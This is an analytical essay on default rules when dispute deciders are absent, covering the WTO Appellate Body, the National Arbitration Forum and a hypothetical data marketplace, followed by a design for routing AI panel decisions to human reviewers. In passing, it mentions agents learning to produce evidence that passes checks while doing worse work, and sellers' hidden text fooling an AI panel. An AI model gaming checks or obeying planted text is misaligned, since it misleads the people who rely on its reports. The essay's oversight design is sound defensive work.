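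The U.S. Supreme Court had eight members for more than a year after Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, because the Senate refused to consider a nominee. That March the Court split four to four in *Friedrichs v. California Teachers Association*, on whether public employees who don't join a union must still pay it fees. A tie leaves the lower court's ruling in place, so the union won. In 2018 a full Court decided the same question against the unions. The senators who kept the seat empty had mostly opposed such fees, so they didn't benefit from the tie in *Friedrichs*, but they gained later when a justice they preferred took the seat.

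### The WTO's empty court

The World Trade Organization handles governments' complaints that other governments have broken trade rules. A panel rules first, and the losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body, as Hart and Murrill (2021) explain in *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. That body has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. Governments fill the seats by consensus, so one formal objection blocks an appointment, according to International Trade Compliance Update. The United States began objecting in 2017, and seats emptied as members' terms ended. After two more terms expired on December 10, 2019, only one member remained.

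American officials say the Appellate Body created obligations that governments had never accepted, and they have listed 56 examples. They also complained that it missed its 90-day deadline and re-examined facts it should have left to panels. Emptying the Appellate Body is a crude answer to complaints about error and excess of power, because it also stops the appeals that would have been decided well. On November 24, 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

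Governments can still file appeals with the empty body, a practice trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". A panel's ruling does not bind the loser while an appeal is pending, and WTO remedies cover only future conduct, so a government that loses can appeal, keep its tariff and owe nothing for the delay.

Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, counted 25 panel reports from 2020 to 2022. Governments appealed 18 of them into the void, and the United States filed eight of those appeals. The government defending its measure filed 17 of the 18, which makes sense because a complainant that loses gains nothing from an appeal nobody can hear. New complaints fell from an average of 24 a year over the previous 25 years to about seven a year. Pahis thinks the risk of a useless victory is almost certainly one reason, though not the only one.

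The United States appealed into the void again on February 23, 2026, after a panel ruled on January 30 that some of its clean-energy tax credits illegally favoured American-made parts. Naidu (2026) points out in *Into the Void* that the American lawyers had not contested the violations. They argued only that the credits protected public morals, and the panel rejected that defence. By Naidu's count, governments have now appealed more than 30 rulings into the void, and developing countries filed over half of those appeals.

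Governments that want the court back also appeal into the void. In November 2025, the European Union appealed a panel ruling in Indonesia's favor on steel duties, saying the panel had made serious legal errors. In EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), EU diplomats acknowledged that such appeals effectively block a dispute. They said Indonesia had turned down repeated offers of arbitration and had itself appealed another case into the void. Indonesia complained that the EU had not offered arbitration in the steel case. Neither side had a reason to stop making such appeals while the other could still make them.

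The damage is smaller than one would expect from the number of stuck cases, because panels still work and some losing governments comply. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* argues that the main lines of the Appellate Body's case law have become part of the WTO's "informal constitution", which panels continue to apply. That helps keep rulings consistent, but a government that has appealed a ruling into the void still doesn't have to obey it.

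### A substitute for some members

In April 2020, 19 WTO members created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), promising to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration for as long as the Appellate Body cannot sit. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten review only questions of law and aim to finish within 90 days. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). That total counts the EU and its 27 states separately. If the EU is counted as one member, membership has grown from 26 at the end of 2023 to 35.

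The first MPIA award, in December 2022, ruled against Colombia's duties on frozen fries from three EU countries. Colombia's first attempt to comply failed, and it revoked the duties only in March 2026, according to EU Reporter's *Access to Colombia’s frozen fries market restored for EU exporters* (2026). The second award, in July 2025, reversed a panel that had sided with China in a dispute with the EU over patent lawsuits. *Some MPIA Updates* (2025) lists three newer disputes whose parties agreed at the outset to use the arrangement. The MPIA has produced only two awards in six years, but some members also accepted panel rulings they could have appealed. Where arbitration was available, losing respondents appealed in only two of the five disputes Pahis examined. That sample is tiny, but it suggests that many appeals into the void are attempts to gain time.

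The arrangement's main gap is that it covers a dispute only if both sides belong to it. The United States has stayed out and says the arrangement repeats the Appellate Body's overreach. India has also stayed out, partly because it thinks a working substitute would reduce pressure on the United States to restore the original, according to Lari-Williams (2026), in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*. India may be right, but that pressure seems to have achieved little, since 102 proposals have failed.

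Turkey, a non-member, agreed to arbitrate an appeal in its dispute with the EU over medicines. The same agreement covered a steel case in which Turkey was the complainant, so each government stood to lose if the other blocked a ruling by appealing into the void. That balance is rare once a dispute has begun. Pahis argues that agreement gets harder when both sides know who will benefit from having no appeal. This is a good reason to settle the default beforehand.

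### The National Arbitration Forum

American consumer contracts have faced a similar vacancy. The National Arbitration Forum was a private Minnesota company that many lenders and retailers named as arbitrator in their standard terms. In July 2009 the state's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued it for presenting itself as neutral while hiding ties to debt collectors. Her complaint alleged that a New York investment group had stakes in both the Forum and a large collection business. Law firms linked to that business had filed nearly 60% of the 214,000 consumer claims the Forum handled in 2006. Within days the Forum settled and agreed to take no new consumer cases. The settlement stopped an arbitrator that had probably been captured by its repeat customers, but it left every consumer contract that still named the Forum without its chosen arbitrator.

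Section 5 of the Federal Arbitration Act lets a judge appoint a substitute arbitrator when there is "a lapse in the naming" of one, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a forum's closure counts as such a lapse. In *Khan v. Dell* (2012), a customer sued Dell in a class action over allegedly defective laptops. Dell's terms required disputes to be resolved "exclusively" by arbitration that the Forum administered. The Third Circuit found it unclear whether "exclusively" referred to arbitration or to the Forum, resolved the doubt in favour of arbitration, and held that a judge could appoint a substitute. The Seventh Circuit also allowed a substitute in *Green v. U.S. Cash Advance* (2013), a payday-loan case.

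In *Ranzy v. Tijerina* (2010), the Fifth Circuit refused to appoint a substitute for the National Arbitration Forum because the contract made the Forum an essential part of the agreement. In *Moss v. First Premier Bank* (2016), a judge sent a borrower to arbitration, but the Forum declined to take her case. The Second Circuit held that the parties had agreed to arbitrate only before the Forum, so she could go to court.

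The default a court picks can affect whether customers pursue small claims at all. A customer with a $500 complaint about a laptop will rarely find it worth arbitrating alone, but a class action can combine thousands of such complaints. Dell's terms barred class claims in arbitration, so a substitute arbitrator would have protected Dell from a class action as well as kept the dispute out of court. Dell had at least chosen the Forum while it was still open. The lender in *Green* was still using a form that named the Forum years after it had closed to consumers, so the lender has a weaker claim to a judge's help.

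### Five defaults for the dataset dispute

Suppose the buyer challenges the panel's ruling for the seller and no reviewer is available. The buyer already has the data.

| Default | What happens to the $2,000 | Who gains from the vacancy | Where a similar default applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision stands | The seller gets it | The seller, and the marketplace through its commission | A tied U.S. Supreme Court |
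| Prior state restored | The buyer gets it back and must delete the data | The buyer, especially one who keeps a copy | A WTO ruling appealed into the void |
| Money split | Each side gets $1,000 | The side with the weaker case | UMA's "unknown" answer |
| System stops | It stays in escrow | Whoever can wait longer, and whoever earns the interest | An Arbitrum freeze that the DAO never resolves |
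| Named substitute decides | It depends on the ruling | The side that the substitute tends to favour, if either | The MPIA |

Letting the first decision stand is less cautious than it looks, because the decisions people challenge are the doubtful ones. If there are 500 appeals a month and half are justified, this default leaves 250 errors in place, while review by the human who is right 90% of the time would leave 50. Meanwhile, the marketplace saves the reviewer's pay, about $10,000 a month at $60 an hour, and keeps its commission on the disputed sales.

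Restoring the prior state gives buyers a reason to challenge every ruling while the post is empty. They may also keep it empty, for example by objecting to each proposed reviewer. It is hard to verify that a buyer has deleted the data, so some buyers would end up with both the data and the money.

Splitting the disputed amount equally when there is a deadlock favors buyers with weak cases. In a $2,000 dispute, a buyer with a 30% chance of winning can expect $600 on average from a hearing but gets $1,000 from a deadlock. A buyer with no case gains the most. If buyers learned that the vacancy would last, they could get $1,000 back on every $2,000 purchase by inventing a complaint.

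If the system stops, neither side has the money, but waiting is harder on one side than the other. A small seller who needs $2,000 for rent may accept $800 from a large buyer just to end the dispute. The marketplace could also gain by earning interest on the money in escrow. If 500 cases of $2,000 each get stuck every month, escrow holds $6 million after six months. At 4% annual interest, the marketplace would earn $20,000 a month, twice what a reviewer costs.

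A named substitute is usually the best of the five defaults, because the case still gets a hearing. But a party can try to get its case sent to the substitute. If the seller wins 60% of cases before the usual reviewer and 75% before the substitute, a vacancy is worth $300 to the seller. Drawing the substitute at random from a pool that both sides accepted before the sale makes that advantage harder to find. The substitute may also be missing, particularly if the marketplace has stopped paying both bodies, so the list has to end in one of the other four defaults or in a public court.

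### Who should not profit

These examples suggest that no one who can cause a vacancy should benefit from the default outcome. The rule should cover everyone with that power, because punishing only those who used it would require someone to investigate the cause, and the decider who might have done that is missing. Governments also rarely admit to blocking a judge for gain, and the American complaints about the Appellate Body may well be sincere.

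The principle is fairly easy to apply in the marketplace. If an outside body recruits the reviewers and neither party can veto them, it is mainly the marketplace that can cause a vacancy, by withholding payment. Suppose it earns a 5% commission, or $100 on the disputed sale, and must give that up whenever a challenge waits more than 30 days. Leaving 500 challenges unheard would then cost it $50,000 a month, five times the cost of the reviewer. The marketplace should also receive no interest on the escrow. A substitute, whose fee the marketplace has paid in advance, would then decide who gets the $2,000.

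The WTO is a harder case because no fixed default can keep every government from benefiting from a deadlock. On October 27, 2026, members discussed making panel reports final, which would stop losing respondents from blocking rulings by appealing to the empty Appellate Body. Brazil has proposed a milder step, a political promise not to make such appeals. But if panel reports became final whenever the Appellate Body was empty, a government that had just won several panel cases would have a reason to keep it empty. Any government can block an appointment, and the same government may be a complainant one year and a respondent the next, so the default that benefits it can change.

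The better remedy there is to take away the power to cause the vacancy. Governments could appoint members by majority vote, or let each member stay until a successor arrives, though a government that liked the current members could then block their successors. Making panel reports final would leave panel mistakes uncorrected, and the MPIA's reversal in the Chinese patent case shows that an appeal can change the result. Final panel reports still seem better than leaving appeals undecided, which lets even a respondent that concedes the violation escape the ruling.

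The principle also helps with the Forum's old contracts. Borrowers did not write the clause and could not close the Forum, so sending them to court by default gives them no reason to cause a vacancy. A lender can cause one by picking the forum and never updating its form contract, so it should not get a substitute that preserves everything it wanted from the clause. The principle helps little in Dell's case, because neither side could have closed the Forum. A judge then has to rely on the contract's most plausible meaning.

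### When every default favours one side

Disputed money can be held in escrow until someone is available to decide, but some disputes have no neutral interim arrangement. Suppose a woman complains that a dataset on the marketplace contains her medical records, the seller denies it, and no reviewer is available. Leaving the listing up favors the seller until the vacancy is filled, and taking it down favors her, though neither of them caused the vacancy.

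One way to choose is to ask which mistake could be repaired later. If the dataset earns $3,000 a month and the vacancy lasts two months, wrongly taking it down costs the seller about $6,000, which the marketplace could repay. Nobody can recall medical records that 40 buyers have already copied. The marketplace should therefore hide only the disputed records if it can find them, and otherwise take down the whole listing.

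A rival could abuse that rule by filing a false privacy complaint whenever the reviewers were away. Requiring a $6,000 bond would deter the rival but also shut out a patient without savings. A small bond with a penalty for proven fraud would be a reasonable compromise, though some false complaints would still succeed for a while.

Sometimes neither mistake is repairable. If the dataset is the seller's only product, two months without sales might close the business, and no later payment would bring it back. A default then only determines who is harmed. For such disputes, the marketplace needs a substitute decider on call before it opens, and it should stop accepting new listings of sensitive data if it cannot keep one.

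## Designing the route to a human in AI decision systems

A human substitute on call is useful only if the software must accept their decision. Most of the recent proposals for running AI agents send hard cases to a human, but they disagree about whether the human can overrule the software. Some leave this open. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) points out that AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments, records that a user authorised a purchase but does not define how to resolve a dispute over it.

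### Who has the last word in recent proposals

RAILS closes some disputes as "unverifiable" and, in the rest, counts a human arbiter's answer as only one vote among several. One reason to limit the human's role is that people can miss breaches, as in a worked example by de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan. An AI agent fixes a software bug for a $1,500 fee but adds an outside package that the contract forbids. A human engineer approves the change without noticing the package. A simple rule-checking program catches it, and the client withholds $200.

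De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan built a working version of RAILS and tested it with nine language models on 180 invented cases. Four of the models, working alone, never approved defective work that was supported only by the agent's own report, but they approved at most half of the legitimate work. RAILS approved none of that defective work with any model, because it does not allow payment based only on an agent's report. In a separate simulation, a strict evidence requirement let no payments through, and relaxing it for small sums let about 41% through. None of the tests included a human arbiter.

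*Faramesh* (2026), a design for software that checks an agent's actions before they run, gives the human a similar role. When a person approves a suspended action, the approval changes the information the software holds. The software then applies its rules again and releases the action only if they allow it. This stops a tired or bribed approver from releasing something the rules forbid, but a person who sees that a rule is wrong has to get it changed before the action can run.

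*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes AULA, an architecture in which software checks each act of an agent against legal instructions that a responsible person approved in advance. The software sends the person only the acts that those instructions do not settle. A learning component, trained on the person's past decisions, may narrow what the agent can do but never widen it. Its mistakes can therefore block a good act or miss a bad one, but they cannot authorise an act the instructions forbid. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is less strict because it lets an agent's authority grow back when the evidence improves, up to a ceiling that its owner set.

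AULA also limits how many cases can reach a person, and an agent cannot approve requests from its own copies. But if the person consistently approves one kind of act, the learning component can propose that such acts no longer require approval, and the person has to approve that change only once. Someone who approves everything unread would create the record that supports such a proposal. Blycha and colleagues accept that their system records thoughtless approvals but does not prevent them.

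The one-way rule suits permissions, where wrongly refusing is usually safer than wrongly allowing. It is less useful in a dispute, where refusing the $2,000 refund favours the seller as much as granting it favours the buyer. The responsible person also answers for the agent, so they have a stake in the outcome when the agent's owner is in a dispute with another firm.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) divides the powers differently. Agents write the operating rules, software carries them out, and humans judge. If the human judges do not act, the software can still freeze suspect work, and agents that perform badly gradually lose tasks. A companion paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), gives a dispute to a panel of three people with 72 hours to decide, and their ruling can lead to a change in the rules. One seat goes to the complaining firm's compliance officer, who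 knows the case but is paid by one side. That seat is hard to reconcile with Ruan's own remedy for capture, which is to keep overseers apart from those they oversee.

Two other designs limit what an agent may do while it waits. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces what agents may do when they cannot reach the responsible authority. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) suspends the agent until a higher authority answers. Neither design lets an agent gain power because an authority is absent, but either may harm a party waiting for a payment.

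| Proposal | Who has the last word | What its designers have built or tested |
|---|---|---|
| RAILS | A weighted vote that can include a human | A working version, run on invented cases and about 1.23 million simulated events, without the human part |
| AULA | The responsible person, or a court afterwards | A simulation is under way, with no results yet |
| AgentCity | Humans | An experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents, with its plan registered in advance |
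| Ruan's panel | Three people | An illustrative case on paper, with no real dispute |
| The runtime from Liu and colleagues | The responsible authority | Small checks on assigning work to machines and recovering from failed writes, but no complete run |
| Tallam's architecture | A higher authority | The core rule engine, which decides in millionths of a second, but no full-system test |

The measurements of RAILS and Tallam's engine cover only software. Better evidence on the human role comes from studies of people at work, such as Anthropic's test in which most users approved a dangerous command.

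### Why the two aims conflict

A reviewer avoids rubber-stamping by knowing the subject, taking time over the file and having the power to change the result. The usual protections against capture tend to reduce both the reviewer's knowledge of the subject and their power to change the result.

Rotating outsiders through the job gives interested parties less time to influence them, but newcomers make more mistakes. Suppose a new reviewer is right 80% of the time for the first two months and 90% of the time after that. The average is 86.7% over a six-month term and 89.2% over a two-year term. With 5,300 cases a month, the shorter term would add about 130 wrong decisions each month.

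Giving a reviewer more power also gives dishonest sellers more reason to influence the reviewer. A reviewer who can decide only one $2,000 case is worth at most $2,000 to a dishonest seller. If the reviewer can also change how the panel counts duplicates, and the change affects 200 claims a month, the decision is worth up to $400,000 a month to sellers as a group. But if the reviewer can't make that change, the panel will keep miscounting duplicates.

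Acting quickly limits harm but leaves less time to read the file. If a seller's hidden text fools the panel in 20 cases a day, each day's delay costs buyers $40,000. But a reviewer who has to act within ten minutes could mistake an unusual file for an attack and cut off an honest seller's income. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming arbitrators, evidence standards and cancellation periods before a valuable deal, but acknowledges that deals can still be contested only at human speed. Software can hold the money immediately and leave the ruling for later, provided someone limits how long the hold can last.

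Publishing the reasons for decisions helps outsiders spot a biased reviewer, but parties can also use them to learn how to pass the checks. If the marketplace announces that two reviews count as duplicates when 90% of their words match, a dishonest seller will change 11% of the words. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan list this problem among the limits of RAILS because agents may learn to produce evidence that satisfies the checks while doing worse work.

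### The full route for a $2,000 dispute

The marketplace still closes 4,700 of its 10,000 monthly disputes automatically. It sends the other 5,300 to a human because Kota's results suggest that the panel would get about 30% of them wrong.

A losing party can appeal an automatic decision within seven days for a $300 fee, which the marketplace refunds if the appeal succeeds. The fee should deter most weak appeals, and an outside body can waive it for someone who cannot pay. Separate auditors recheck 300 randomly chosen closed cases, because the models can be wrong without showing any uncertainty. Cases with signs of hidden instructions, objections to jurisdiction or claims about personal data always go to a human, because agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right in such cases. A court or regulator can also order the marketplace to reopen cases.

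One reviewer decides each case, drawn at random from a pool of 20 so that neither side can choose. A specialist in the data trade can advise in writing but has no vote, so the reviewer gets expert advice without needing ties to the trade.

The reviewer first sees the listing, the terms, the dataset and both sides' arguments, but not the panel's answer, and records their own duplicate count and refund. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), by contrast, a human approver's package includes the software's plan, its confidence and the alternatives. That is reasonable for routine actions, but in a dispute it makes agreeing with the software too easy. Nobody can alter the package once the software has created it, which is worth copying because a log can later prove what the reviewer saw. Software may point the reviewer to matching rows in the dataset, but it should run on a different model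 from the panel's so that it is less likely to miss the same ones. In an appeal against an automatic decision, the reviewer sees the panel's answer after recording their own, because the panel is usually right in those cases.

Reviewers decide flagged and appealed cases from scratch because the panel gets many of them wrong. Audited cases need more caution because only about six of the 300 are wrong. An auditor who is right 90% of the time would correct five of those errors but overturn 29 right decisions. The marketplace should change an audited result only if a second auditor, working independently, agrees. That would still correct about five errors but overturn only about three right decisions.

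Each review takes 20 minutes on average, and a reviewer can spend longer on a hard case because the monthly caseload has a cap. Another 20 minutes would cost $20, the value of one percentage point of accuracy in a $2,000 dispute. Detecting a gain that small would take thousands of audited cases, but the marketplace can at least test for a gain of five points with about 300 cases in each group.

A second reviewer decides a random tenth of the flagged cases and any case in which the loser asks for another review. This reviewer does not see the first one's answer. If the two disagree, a third reviewer decides. The ruling is then final within the marketplace, because further reviewers of the same skill would add about as many errors as they removed.

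| Work | Reviews a month |
|---|---|
| Cases with a split or low-confidence panel | 5,300 |
| Appeals against automatic decisions (5% of 4,700) | 235 |
| Random second reviews | 530 |
| Second reviews that losers request (5% of 5,535) | 277 |
| Third reviews after a disagreement (18% of 807) | 145 |
| Planted cases (20 for each reviewer) | 400 |
| Total | 6,887 |

Twenty reviewers can handle 7,200 reviews a month, which leaves a little room for unexpected cases. At $60 an hour, they cost $192,000 a month, or about $19 per dispute. The panel alone would make about 1,700 wrong decisions. If the reviewers are right 90% of the time, about 630 of these would remain before any appeals or second reviews. The marketplace would then pay roughly $180 for each wrong decision it avoided.

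The outside body recruits the reviewers, chooses the panel's models and receives its fee a year in advance. Reviewers earn the same salary whatever they decide. They serve a single two-year term, so nobody can reward them with another, and their start dates are staggered so that they don't all leave at once. For a year afterwards they may not work for the marketplace or a large seller, because the hope of a job can influence a reviewer as much as a bribe.

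In an emergency, software can immediately hold the payments in a suspicious group of cases, but only a human can release them. AULA's one-way rule works well here because a few days' delay usually does less harm than paying a fraudster. A duty officer at the outside body must confirm or lift the hold within 72 hours. If nobody decides by then, the payments stay on hold and the marketplace forfeits its commission, so neither the fraudster nor the marketplace gains from the missed deadline. The marketplace also compensates honest sellers for the delay.

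If no reviewer takes an ordinary case within 14 days, it goes to a prepaid substitute, and after 30 days the marketplace loses its commission. After 60 days either side can go to an outside arbitrator at the marketplace's expense, so leaving a post vacant costs the marketplace more than filling it. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) distinguishes two things worth rehearsing: whether a system can wait safely, or do less, while the responsible person is briefly away, and whether a successor can take over completely. The marketplace could test the first by running for a day without its duty officer, and the second by giving the substitutes a day's cases without warning.

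Three reviewers drawn at random have the power to suspend a bad instruction and reopen the cases it affected, while the owner still writes the replacement. Using three reviewers instead of one makes this power harder to capture. If a seller had captured four of the 20 reviewers, a single reviewer drawn at random would be a captured one 20% of the time, but a panel of three would have a captured majority only about 9% of the time.

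Each month the outside body publishes:

- how many cases closed with and without a human;
- audited error rates, separately for mistakes against buyers and against sellers;
- each reviewer's refund rate, under a code number;
- the share of right and of wrong panel answers that reviewers changed;
- waiting times and the number of cases that reached a default.

*DelegateEval* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents that work for clients, recommends judging human intervention by whether the right issue reaches someone with the authority and expertise to deal with it in time. It also keeps results in the record after a human takes over, which would stop the marketplace from dropping the panel's failures from its figures once a reviewer had fixed them. The parties receive full reasons at once. The public learns what the rules mean, for example that repeated reviews are a defect, but not the exact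 test for spotting repeats, so the outside body has to check that test.

These choices rest on assumptions that could be wrong, and each would fail in a different way.

| Part of the route | Failure that would show the choice was wrong |
|---|---|
| Triggers | Audits keep finding closed cases with the same kind of error |
| Random outside reviewers | Specialists with no ties to either side do much better on the same test files |
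| Hidden panel answer | Reviewers who see the answer first, in a random trial, make fewer mistakes |
| Fresh decisions | The panel improves until fewer than about 21% of its answers in reviewed cases are wrong, so that correcting only clear errors would do better |
| Twenty minutes a case | Cases that randomly receive 40 minutes come out at least five points more accurate |
| Appointment and pay | Reviewers' rulings drift towards one side as their terms end |
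| Second review | Second reviewers repeat the first reviewer's mistakes on planted cases |
| Emergency stop | Most holds hit honest sellers, or fraudsters collect for days before one begins |
| Default outcome | Many cases reach the substitutes, and one side wins more often there |
| Power to correct the system | Reviewers reverse the same mistake month after month |
| Published measures | Sellers' files cluster just inside a limit they have worked out from the rulings |

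### A cheaper route for small disputes

Suppose the marketplace also has 100,000 disputes a month over $10 purchases. At $20 each, human reviews would cost $2 million a month to settle claims worth $1 million. A panel that is wrong in 10.4% of cases would send about $104,000 a month to the wrong side. RAILS gives its lowest-risk deals one automatic check and immediate payment, which is cheap but leaves no time to object before payment.

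In the cheaper route, the panel's majority decides each case, even when the models disagree, and the marketplace tells both sides that no human will read it. Humans instead decide groups of similar disputes. Software groups claims that share a seller, a type of listing or an instruction to the panel, and a reviewer takes over once the claims in a group total $500. If 800 buyers complain about one seller's duplicates, for example, $8,000 is at stake and a three-hour review costs $180. The reviewer decides the common question without seeing the panel's answer, and the software applies the ruling to the whole group. The reviewer then checks 50 randomly chosen claims from the group. If more than about five do not fit the ruling, the software has grouped cases that are not alike.

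A mistake in a group ruling can affect hundreds of people, so any group worth over $5,000 gets a second reviewer. The same outside body appoints the reviewers, who keep the power to suspend a bad instruction. The emergency hold also stays, because it adds little burden when nobody uses it.

A loser can still get a human review by putting down a $20 deposit, which is refunded if they win. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, a wronged buyer gains $7 on average (0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $20), while a buyer who deserved to lose forfeits $17 on average (0.1 × $10 − 0.9 × $20). The deposit works only if the buyer's agent can file the appeal at almost no cost. Spending $20 to correct a $10 mistake is wasteful in a single case, but the expense gives the marketplace a reason to improve the panel. The deposit has failed if audits find many wronged losers and hardly any of them used it.

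When the panel gives no answer, the buyer gets a refund, up to three times a quarter. A seller with many customers can absorb an occasional $10 loss, and the limit discourages invented complaints. If many buyers get exactly three refunds, the limit is too generous. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which covers agents that hire other agents, proposes that an error found after the money has moved should still lower the reputation of the agent that did the work. The marketplace could likewise lower the seller's rating and recover the money from later sales.

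Disputes should take the full route when more than the purchase price is at stake. For example, a $10 file may contain someone's medical records, or one more lost dispute may close a seller's account.

Reviewers also decide 600 randomly selected cases a month, which costs $12,000 and lets the marketplace estimate the panel's error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. If the marketplace adds 100 one-hour group reviews and 500 deposit appeals, the total is $28,000, or 28 cents per dispute, compared with the 50 cents it earns from its 5% commission on a $10 sale.

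The cheaper route is most vulnerable to a seller who spreads one scam over many accounts so that no group reaches $500. If the scam produces 300 of the 100,000 disputes, the random sample has an 84% chance of including at least one of them but only a 54% chance of including at least two, and a single case looks like an ordinary mistake. Reviewers should therefore compare each error with those from earlier months. If they keep finding related cases that the software put in separate groups, the marketplace needs a different way of grouping them.
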